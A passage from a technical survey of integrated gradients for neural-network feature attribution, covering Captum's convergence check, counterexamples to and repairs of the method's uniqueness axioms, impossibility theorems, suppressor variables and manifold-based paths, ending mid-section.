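Captum, the open-source library that Miglani and colleagues used, can return the completeness gap together with the attributions, under the name "convergence delta". Given the ways in which this number can mislead, a user should also run a few further checks:

1. Compute the gap for several numbers of steps. If it doesn't shrink, the function may contain a jump, which has no gradient to add up. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that banks' forecasting models often sort continuous quantities into discrete buckets, which produces such jumps.
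2. Compare the individual attributions, or at least the ranking of the features, with those from a run with many more steps.
3. Plot the output and the size of the gradients along the line, as Miglani and colleagues recommend, to see how much of the map comes from the flat stretch.
4. For a model that runs in 16-bit arithmetic, repeat some of the explanations in 32-bit arithmetic.

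## The uniqueness claims refuted and repaired, 2021 to 2025

The two claims used in 2017 to justify preferring integrated gradients to other complete methods are false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy all of implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers found counterexamples and proved corrected versions with additional axioms.

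### A path that goes round in a loop

Sundararajan and colleagues gave no proof of their claim about path methods. They cited Friedman's theorem and remarked that dividing a cost is mathematically the same problem as attribution with a baseline of zero. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues compared the theorem's assumptions with what is true of neural networks:

| | Cost sharing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
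| Function | never falls when a demand rises | can rise or fall |
| Partial derivatives | continuous | can jump at the kinks of ReLUs |
| Baseline | zero, with a cost of zero | any input, with any output |
| Shares | never negative | can be negative |

The claim fails because of the signs. Friedman's theorem excludes negative shares, but completeness requires some negative attributions whenever a network's output falls.

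Before testing the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues had to interpret its term "path methods". The term has to include averages of path methods, because an average satisfies the same four axioms. It also has to be limited to monotone paths, because Friedman's theorem covers only those.

The counterexample uses a path that doubles back. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path goes once round the unit square before ending at the input. It is a slightly simpler version of a path in their paper.

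| Step | Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

The method satisfies all four axioms, as every path method does, but no average of monotone paths can give the attributions (−1, 2). On the unit square, the product never falls when x₁ or x₂ rises, so any monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature an attribution of at least zero, and so does any average of such paths.

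Each further loop subtracts 1 from x₁'s attribution and adds 1 to x₂'s, so 100 loops give (−100, 101). Loops in both directions, suitably averaged, can produce any two attributions that add up to 1. The four axioms therefore place no limit on how a method divides a simple product.

Two later claims fail for the same reason. In 2020 Xu and colleagues, who introduced Blur IG, claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance. A loop stretched to fit the rectangle between baseline and input can also satisfy affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues used a loop followed by the straight line, which gives attributions of (−2/3, 5/3) for the function x₁x₂².

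Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms. They wrote a model as the difference of two nondecreasing functions and treated the attributions for each function as cost shares, which cannot be negative. They assumed that linearity and affine scale invariance were enough to justify this step. But for models with one feature, the method that always returns F(x') − F(x), the change in output with the wrong sign, has both properties and gives a negative share whenever the output rises.

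### A bent path that preserves symmetry

The claim about symmetry fails for another reason. Symmetry preservation applies only to two features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In 2021 Lerma and Lucas proved that the axiom requires such features to have equal values all along the path, if the path is smooth and every feature keeps moving towards its input value. It does not constrain features whose input or baseline values differ. The 2017 proof used a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, where the axiom applies to every pair of features. Its conclusion is correct there but does not extend to other inputs.

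Lerma and Lucas's own counterexample adds a bend to the straight line, which disappears when the two features have equal values. They say that the resulting path is always monotone, but from (0, 0) to (1, 3) x₁ starts by moving backwards. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path that is always monotone:

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²).

Two features with equal values in the input and in the baseline have the same exponent, so they move together and get equal attributions whenever they are interchangeable in the model. For the input (1, 1/2) and a baseline of zero, however, x₁ moves as t and x₂ as ½t^(1/4), so x₂ does most of its moving early. The attributions for F = x₁x₂ are

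A₁ = ∫₀¹ ½t^(1/4) dt = 2/5 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · ⅛t^(−3/4) dt = 1/10.

They add up to the output of 1/2, but integrated gradients gives (1/4, 1/4).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger version of the axiom, which requires that if two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline swaps their attributions. This does not single out the straight line either, because the bent path uses the same formula for every feature and so satisfies the stronger axiom too.

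Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line unless another path is justified. But economists had already studied serial cost sharing, a path method that preserves symmetry and is not artificial. Its path always keeps the coordinates of two agents with equal demands equal. In the example above, the path goes from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) and then to (1, 1/2), which gives attributions of (3/8, 1/8).

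### Completeness in networks with kinks

Lerma and Lucas also repaired the proof of completeness. Their proof assumes a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. Networks of weighted sums and ReLUs satisfy this condition because each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

The output along the path, g(t) = F(γ(t)), then also changes at a limited rate, because the path's speed is limited. Integrating the slope of such a function gives its total change, even if the slope is undefined at isolated points. At almost every t, the chain rule splits the slope of g into one term per feature, and the integrals of these terms are the attributions.

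The chain rule requires F to be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Lerma and Lucas had to assume this separately because Rademacher's theorem guarantees only that F is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space. A path has no volume, so F can fail to be differentiable at every point on it, as max(x₁, x₂) does along the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, the kinks lie on finitely many flat surfaces, and a straight line can run along one only if both its ends lie on it. An input whose features are random real numbers almost never lies on such a surface. Photographs are less random, and if a network takes the larger of two neighbouring signals, those signals may be tied in a uniformly white area all the way from a black baseline to the photograph.

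For max(x₁, x₂), the slope that the software assigns to ReLU at zero affects only how the attribution is split between the features. The sum is still correct, because the contributions of x₁ and x₂ through ReLU(x₁ − x₂) cancel along the diagonal. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, whose slope at zero is always 1/2, gives each feature half.

### Non-decreasing positivity

To rule out loops, Lundstrom and colleagues added non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers F. The loop violates this axiom because it gives x₁ an attribution of −1 for the product. Under their corrected theorem, a method for models with continuous partial derivatives satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. The theorem omits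 implementation invariance because it defines a method as a rule for functions, so equivalent networks automatically get the same attributions.

The proof turns an arbitrary model into a cost function. Lundstrom and colleagues first show that only the values of F between baseline and input matter. If two models agree there, their difference is constant in that region, so non-decreasing positivity applies to both the difference and its negative. Every attribution of the difference must therefore be zero. The proof then shifts and flips the axes so that the baseline is zero and no input feature is negative.

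The model's output may still fall as a feature rises, but adding a steep enough linear function prevents this. For example, x₁x₂ − x₁ falls as x₁ rises from 0 to 1 unless x₂ is 1. Adding x₁ gives x₁x₂, which never falls, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. For the input (1, 1), the dummy and completeness axioms require the added function x₁ to have the attributions (1, 0). By linearity, subtracting these from the attributions for x₁x₂ gives the attributions for the original model, which are therefore the same average of paths applied to that model.

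A second theorem extends the result to ReLU networks, with the same weights on the paths. It requires that the method be defined for the network and that almost none of the paths spend any length of time on the network's kinks.

Non-decreasing positivity is as reasonable for a network as for a bill. People read a negative attribution as evidence that a feature lowered the score, which makes no sense if no feature ever lowers it. However, the axiom rules out non-monotone paths, such as those of Blur IG, which are sometimes useful. Lundstrom and colleagues mention conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons. As the input moves along the straight line, a neuron's activation can rise and fall, so the path through the activations need not be monotone.

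### Four ways to single out the straight line

The corrected theorem leaves every average of monotone paths in play, including the Shapley-Shubik method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) proved four results that single out integrated gradients:

| Deciding axiom | Methods considered | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | those with a single monotone path | affine scale invariance |
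| Proportionality | all | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | all | completeness, linearity, dummy |
| Rule for monomials | all, but only for smooth models | linearity, continuity |

If the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, symmetry preservation makes all features move together, so the path is straight. Affine scale invariance extends this to every other baseline and input, because changing each feature's units and zero point can turn its baseline value into zero and its input value into one. The only exceptions are features with the same value in both, which stay fixed on a monotone path.

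The bent path fails this test. Measuring x₂ in half-units changes the input (1, 1/2) to (1, 1), where the path is straight and the attributions are (1/4, 1/4) instead of (2/5, 1/10). Serial cost sharing fails in the same way.

Affine scale invariance is hard to reject for a table whose columns have different units, but it is less compelling for photographs. All pixels of a greyscale image have the same unit, so raising them at equal speed is a meaningful alternative to the straight line. Programs often rescale the red, green and blue values of colour images separately, though, which gives them different units. The theorem also considers only single-path methods. This excludes Shapley-Shubik, which satisfies both axioms, and the only justification is again that a single path takes less computation.

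Proportionality, which economists call average-cost pricing, requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. The uniqueness theorem based on this axiom repairs Sundararajan and Najmi's argument by adding the missing assumption, non-decreasing positivity. It does not assume that the method uses a path.

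Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first to suit cost sharing better than machine learning, but there is an argument for it in networks. A unit receives only a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output doesn't depend on which pixel supplied a given part of that sum. Affine scale invariance extends proportionality to weighted sums, so the two axioms together require each pixel's attribution to be proportional to what it adds to the sum.

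The argument is weaker if a feature's presence matters more than its size. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) and the input is (1, 3), so the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output to zero. Proportionality requires the attributions (1/4, 3/4), but someone who wants to know which features were needed may prefer the equal split that Shapley-Shubik gives.

**Symmetric monotonicity**, an axiom from Young's 1985 work on cost allocation, concerns the attribution per unit, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). If the partial derivative of a model F with respect to feature i is no larger than that of a model G with respect to feature j everywhere between baseline and input, then feature i's attribution per unit in F must be no larger than feature j's in G. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution.

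If the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere, the inequality holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit must also be equal. The proof uses this to determine the attributions for any monomial by moving its exponents from one feature to another. Take F = x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), so that the output is 12:

1. Start with H = x₂³/3, which equals 9 at the input. It depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets all 9, or 3 per unit.
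2. Let G = x₁x₂², which equals 18. Its partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂², the same as that of H with respect to x₂. So x₁ also gets 3 per unit in G, which makes 6. By completeness, x₂ gets the other 12, or 4 per unit.
3. The partial derivative of F with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, the same as that of G with respect to x₂. So x₁ gets 4 per unit in F, which makes 8, and x₂ gets the other 4.

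These are the attributions of integrated gradients, which divides a monomial in proportion to its exponents. Linearity extends the result to all polynomials. For any other smooth model, there are polynomials whose partial derivative with respect to a feature lies just below or just above the model's. By monotonicity, the feature's attribution lies between its attributions for these polynomials, and as their derivatives approach the model's, both bounds converge to the integrated gradients value. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate monotonicity using small differences instead of derivatives.

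The part of the axiom that compares two models for the same feature is easy to accept. If G always responds at least as strongly to a feature as F does, the feature should get at least as much per unit in G. Every monotone path method already satisfies this, so only the comparison between different features can narrow the choice among them. That comparison rules out Shapley-Shubik, which gives x₁ half of the 18 in step 2, or 4.5 per unit, although x₂ gets only 3 per unit in H.

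Someone might defend that difference because in G the sensitivity to x₁ depends on whether x₂ is present, whereas in H the sensitivity to x₂ grows as x₂ itself grows. Symmetric monotonicity treats the two situations alike. This is natural for a bill, where the attribution per unit is a price and two goods with the same marginal cost should have the same price. Users of a network rarely need an attribution per unit of brightness, and have even less need to compare it with an attribution per year of age.

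The last result assumes that a method divides each monomial among its variables in proportion to their exponents. It also assumes continuity, meaning that as one adds terms to the Taylor expansion of F around the baseline, the attributions for the expansion must approach those for F. The printed theorem omits linearity, although the paper's summary table includes it. The result needs linearity because a rule for single monomials does not determine the attributions for their sums.

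The continuity condition is also too strong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply it to all analytic functions, but the Taylor expansion of such a function need not converge at the input. For example, if F = 1/(1 + x²), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, successive Taylor polynomials equal 1, −3, 13, −51 and so on at the input, where F is 0.2. Integrated gradients therefore violates the condition that is supposed to characterise it. Requiring continuity only for polynomials whose gradients approach the gradient of F would avoid the problem.

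Even with that correction, this result is the least persuasive of the four as an argument for integrated gradients, because its main assumption already specifies how the method divides credit for every monomial. A reader who thinks the two features in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ deserve equal credit will reject the assumption.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they suggest using the deciding axioms in their own theorems to identify when integrated gradients is preferable.

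### The open conjecture

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) separates the choice of path from the choice of formula. It takes a smooth path as given and proves that, under certain conditions, the path integral is the only way to divide the change in output along that path among the features. The main condition is that a feature's attribution depends on the model only through the feature's own contributions at each point of the path.

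The proof also needs a second model in which this feature makes the same contributions and all others make none. In that model, the other features get zero attribution by the dummy axiom, so by completeness this feature gets the sum of its contributions, which is the path integral. Such a model may not exist if the path crosses itself, because the gradient must be the same each time the path returns to a point.

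Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, when no path is given, every method satisfying the original four axioms is an average of path methods, if non-monotone paths of bounded length are also allowed. The bound is necessary because an average over longer and longer loops may not exist. For the product x₁x₂, n loops followed by the straight line give attributions of (1/2 + n, 1/2 − n), where negative n means loops in the opposite direction. If n = (−2)ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, each term of the average for x₁ contains (−1)ᵏ, so the sum does not converge.

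No published proof or refutation seems to have appeared since, but the conjecture is false for smooth models. One counterexample modifies integrated gradients by adding the second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, evaluated at a fixed point p, to the attribution of x₁ and subtracting it from that of x₂. The total does not change, and the new rule is linear. If F does not depend on one of these two inputs, the second derivative is zero, so dummy still holds. The rule depends only on the function, so implementation invariance holds too.

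But the rule is not an average of paths with limited length. Consider F = x₁ · sin(kx₂) with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and p = (0, 0). The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is at most 1, so on paths no longer than L, the attribution of x₁ cannot exceed L. The second derivative at p is k, so the new rule gives x₁ an attribution of at least k − 1, which exceeds L when k > L + 1.

The rule is still closely related to loops. Going 1/ε² times round a square of side ε at p has nearly the same effect as adding the second derivative, but the loops' total length, 4/ε, grows without bound as ε shrinks. A weaker conjecture that also allows limits of such averages might therefore be true. The example does not settle the question for ReLU networks, because the second derivative does not exist if the network has a kink at p.

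## Properties the axioms do not secure

The axioms that single out integrated gradients do not guarantee every property that users expect of an explanation. Some of the properties not guaranteed conflict with an axiom. Others hold only for a suitable baseline, or require information that no division of credit among the inputs can provide.

### A larger feature with a smaller share

Two electrical resistors connected in parallel have a combined resistance of

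F = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their separate resistances. Raising either one always raises the combined resistance, so one might expect that raising x₁ would also raise its attribution. This is demand monotonicity, which Sundararajan and Najmi apply to models whose output never falls when the feature rises.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline lacks this property, as does its cost-sharing counterpart. Doubling both resistances doubles F, so the attribution of x₁ is x₁ times the partial derivative of F with respect to x₁ at the input, which equals x₁ · x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)².

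| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | (0.1875, 0.5625) | (0.375, 0.375) |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 1 raises the output by half but lowers the attribution of x₁ by a quarter. On the line to (3, 1), x₁ is three times as large as x₂, and the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is 1/16, compared with 1/4 on the line to (1, 1). The change in x₁ is three times as large but the slope is a quarter as steep, so the attribution is three quarters of what it was. As x₁ grows without limit, the output approaches 1 and the attribution of x₁ approaches 0.

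Shapley-Shubik satisfies demand monotonicity, and Sundararajan and Najmi claim that no other method satisfies it together with linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation. This claim needs non-decreasing positivity as an extra assumption, as does their uniqueness claim for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients satisfies non-decreasing positivity and the other four axioms, so it cannot also satisfy demand monotonicity. The same property had already conflicted with average-cost pricing in cost sharing.

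The version of Shapley values that averages over matching cases in the data lacks this advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with F = 100x₁ + x₂ and data that contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution of x₂ from about 16.1 to −7.9. In these data, x₂ = 0 occurs only together with x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0 gets credit for the large effect of x₁.

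The falling share in the resistor example is defensible as a description of the input (3, 1), where x₂ limits the output more. Raising x₂ slightly would increase the output nine times as much as raising x₁ by the same amount. The mistake is to measure the effect of a change in input by comparing two attributions that each explain a difference from zero. To explain the change from (1, 1) to (3, 1), one can use (1, 1) as the baseline. Only x₁ then differs, so it receives the whole increase of 0.25.

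### Jumps in the credit

Users also expect similar inputs to have similar explanations. Integrated gradients can move all the credit from one feature to another when a small change in the input reverses which is larger. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero, the attributions are (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01).

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the attributions need not be Lipschitz continuous for networks with kinks, meaning that they can change by more than any fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Their example is the function max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), which is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The attributions are (−1, 1.01) at (1, 1.01) and (1, −0.99) at (1, 0.99), although the output is 0.01 at both inputs. (The printed proof swaps the signs, but the conclusion still holds.) Each attribution changes by about 2 between these inputs, and still does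 if both inputs are moved closer to (1, 1) from opposite sides.

For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues do find such a limit. Suppose that the partial derivative for feature i is never larger than M in absolute value, that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the feature's possible values span a range of length r. Then its attribution changes by at most

M + rL/2

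times the distance that the input moves. The first term covers the change in the feature's distance from its baseline value, and the second covers the change in its average partial derivative. The factor 1/2 arises because two lines from the same baseline are, on average, half as far apart as their endpoints.

This guarantee is weak for a model whose gradient changes quickly. For example, x₂ + ln(1 + e^(100(x₁ − x₂)))/100 is a smooth approximation of the maximum. Its attribution to x₁ is 0.38 at (1, 1.01) and 0.62 at (1, 0.99), whereas with the exact maximum the attribution jumps from 0 to 1. For features with a range of 1, the theorem allows the attribution to change 26 times as fast as the input.

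A jump in attributions can be accurate. The output of max(x₁, x₂), for example, depends only on the larger number. Stability can be harmful when an explanation is meant to show someone how to change a decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods with continuous attributions can fail at this task near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice changes abruptly.

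### The same image in different numbers

A developer can record pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compares two networks for handwritten digits, one for each scale. The second network's inputs are the first's plus a vector m, here −1 for every pixel. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b in the first network has bias b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ in the second, which cancels the shift. Both networks therefore have the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

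The paper proposes a further axiom, input invariance, which requires the attributions to stay the same as well. Integrated gradients violates it with an all-zero baseline but satisfies it if every baseline pixel has the lowest value in the data. An example is the two-pixel model F = 3x₁ + x₂, whose equivalent after the shift is 3x₁ + x₂ + 4. The input is a white pixel followed by a black one.

| Version | Input | Baseline | Attributions |
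|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Shifted, baseline unchanged | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Shifted, baseline shifted too | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (3, 0) |

On the new scale, zero means white. The second row correctly explains how the image differs from a white one, but the user may think it explains the difference from a black one.

Affine scale invariance guarantees equal attributions when the model, the input and the baseline change together, so the failure comes from the rule for choosing the baseline. A rule that works for one shift can fail for another. When *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* adds a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusts the model's biases to cancel it, the pattern appears in the attribution map even with the lowest-value baseline. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would remove it from the map. For gradient times input,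 which has no adjustable baseline, the paper designs a shift intended to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the attribution map for a chosen digit.

Developers routinely subtract each feature's training-set average from the data, which makes an all-zero baseline the average image instead of a black one. A user may notice the difference in photographs, but can't check sound recordings or text embeddings by eye in the same way.

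### Features unrelated to the target

Suppose one microphone records a voice and a machine's hum, and a second records only the hum. A model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. The second recording is useful although it contains no information about the voice. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a simple case in which the target z is 1 or −1 and the features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise. The model F = x₁ − x₂ predicts the target perfectly. If z is 1 and η is 5, the input is (6, 5) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (6, −5), so x₂ gets an attribution five times the output in magnitude, even though it is statistically independent of the target.

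They then allow separate but correlated noise in the two features. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂.

The suppressor's attribution is w₂(x₂ − x'₂), which is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or the feature has its baseline value. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is about −1.01 times the informative feature's.

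Wilming and colleagues consider this misleading because they define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Integrated gradients cannot meet that definition. The sensitivity axiom concerns what the model uses, and this model uses x₂. Changing only x₂ changes the model's output, so the axiom requires a non-zero attribution for x₂.

A method that gives suppressors zero credit has to use information about the data. Wilming and colleagues examine one that measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for x₂. But it also credits any feature that merely correlates with the output. An exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores would get as much credit as x₁, which violates the dummy axiom. Tests that remove features also count the suppressor as important, because setting its weight to zero makes the predictions worse.

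The distinction matters when people use attributions to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real target. A model may also use an attribute only to remove its influence from other features. For example, a fairness auditor who sees a large attribution for age cannot tell whether the model penalises older people or corrects another measurement for age.

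*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations with many other methods, including LIME, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper acknowledges that the practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary greatly between fields, and it recommends testing methods on realistic simulated data from the relevant field.

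### What a small change would do

The axioms do not guarantee that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, or that changing a feature with an attribution near zero would have no effect, though people often read attributions this way. The sign is misleading in the rent example, where the number of rooms had an attribution of −50 compared with a typical flat, although each extra room adds 50 to the rent. A user can correct for this by checking whether the feature is above or below its baseline value, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions is reliable for all models.

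Suppose that a user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value. The user has two possible descriptions, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and must choose between them from the attributions alone. The specificity of the user's rule is its lowest probability of being right among all models that fit the first description. Its sensitivity is the same quantity for the second description. The theorem states that

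specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule does better than guessing in the worst case. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, and if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get from its own function alone. Linearity and dummy together imply the second part.
- The baseline value of feature j lies more than δ away from its current value. If there are many baselines, this must be true of at least some of them.
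- The possible models include functions that behave as described near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. The example uses a single feature with baseline 0, current value 1 and δ = 0.1. Straight lines connect the values in each row of the table.

| Model | F(0) | F(0.9) | F(1) | F(1.1) | Attribution |
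|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 |

Near the input, A rises and B falls, but both have the same attribution. A rule that uses the attribution to classify A correctly with probability p is therefore wrong about B with probability p. Conversely, A and C are identical near the input but have very different attributions. Completeness alone determines these attributions, so any other path would give the same ones. The theorem covers Shapley-Shubik as well as integrated gradients.

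The plain gradient avoids this problem because it depends only on the function near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, but in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. For any fixed size of change, a model that is flat at the input and starts to rise halfway through the change has the same gradient at the input as one that stays flat.

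A worst-case theorem does not show how often trained networks resemble model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average over the models F = axⁿ − x at the input 1, where a has a standard normal distribution. They claim that, for certain distributions of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. The printed proof omits the mean of the baselines, so the claim is not generally true unless that mean is zero. With a single baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs differ if a lies between 1/n and 1. This happens in 15 per cent of the models for n = 2 and in 26 per cent for n = 5.

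They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

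The test of direction puts integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage because the test counts a larger attribution as evidence that the feature should rise, whether the feature is above or below the baseline. One of the two baselines was the average of the data, so many features lay below it, and their attributions have the wrong sign even in a linear model. The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, which avoids this error, and it generally did better. Dividing each attribution by xᵢ − x'ᵢ would have made the comparison fairer, although the theorem also applies to that rule.

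The best defence of integrated gradients is that it accounts for the change in output between the baseline and the input, not for how the output changes near the input. In the table, an attribution of 1 for model B correctly describes how much the output rose between 0 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves say that completeness is poorly suited to questions about changes near the input. They object to how people use attributions, and cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

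They recommend answering such questions by changing the feature and running the model again. This is easy for one feature, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90 per cent of the models that respond to a small change, without false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

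### Correlated features and retrained models

Later work looks for impossibility results in simpler settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a result about complex models, and argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions fail even for very simple functions. Models A and B are not complex either. The paper proposes crediting groups of features instead. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), giving the pair a credit of 1 avoids falsely suggesting that half the output would remain without x₁.

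*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them across several equally good models can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here refers to ranking all the features, not to the sum of the attributions. For example, the bank's two models are F = x₁ and F = x₂, and each applicant in the data gets the same score from both. A faithful ranking puts ethnicity first for one model and the district first for the other. A ranking that stays the same when the bank retrains its model is therefore wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

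In these terms, integrated gradients is faithful to each of the bank's models and therefore unstable. The paper includes a computer-checked proof and a template for disclosing this instability to regulators.

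## Paths fitted to data and text, and reweighted gradients

The straight line from the baseline to the input passes through unrealistic inputs, where training does little to constrain a network's gradients. From 2020, researchers tried to address this by bending the path towards realistic inputs, dividing each step's credit differently, or controlling the order in which details appear.

### Surfaces of realistic images

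Most arrangements of 10,000 pixels look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images form a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images, and a fairly short list of numbers can specify an image's position on it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can learn such a surface with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list z, and a decoder g, which turns z back into an image.

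Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, keep the path on this surface. Among all paths z(t) between the two lists for baseline and input, they look for the one that minimises

L = ∫₀¹ ‖dg(z(t))/dt‖ dt,

the total distance that the decoded image travels. Such a shortest path is called a geodesic. An aeroplane's shortest route is a geodesic on the globe, because it cannot take the straight line through the ground. The method has four steps:

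1. Train a VAE on the photographs, plus black and white images so that it can reproduce the usual baselines.
2. Pass all the photographs through the VAE and train the classifier on the reconstructions.
3. Connect the lists for baseline and input by a chain of intermediate points, and shift these points until the decoded images change as little as possible from one to the next.
4. Integrate the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

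The attributions now depend on how features vary together in the data. Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the curve x₂ = x₁². For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the only realistic path gives attributions of (1/3, 2/3), while the straight path gives (1/2, 1/2). The method therefore doesn't preserve symmetry. It is still linear because the path does not depend on the classifier, but another VAE could give different attributions for the same classifier. Zaher and colleagues claim that every path method satisfies sensitivity, but a path can violate it if a feature reverses direction, and the method allows a pixel to brighten and then darken along the path.

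The tests used photographs of pets and flowers. "Largest change" is the most the attributions moved when the image changed slightly. Lower values are better in all four columns.

| Method | Pets: infidelity | Pets: largest change | Flowers: infidelity | Flowers: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.65 | 0.87 | 15.26 | 0.74 |
| Blur IG | 6.41 | 0.75 | 12.19 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 4.30 | 0.42 | 9.81 | 0.38 |
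| Manifold IG | 1.86 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 0.21 |

Manifold IG also resisted attacks on the attributions. On one network trained on pet images, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for integrated gradients. But the attackers had optimised the images against the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses, which gives any other path an advantage. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

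The second step is a bigger limitation because the classifier in these tests was trained on reconstructions. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier would have to retrain it or apply the method outside the conditions tested. Related methods use a baseline that makes the attributions point along the surface, or extend the formula to surfaces in general. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that work of this kind has used image data.

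### The path of least resistance

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also look for a geodesic, but they measure length by the model's output instead of the picture:

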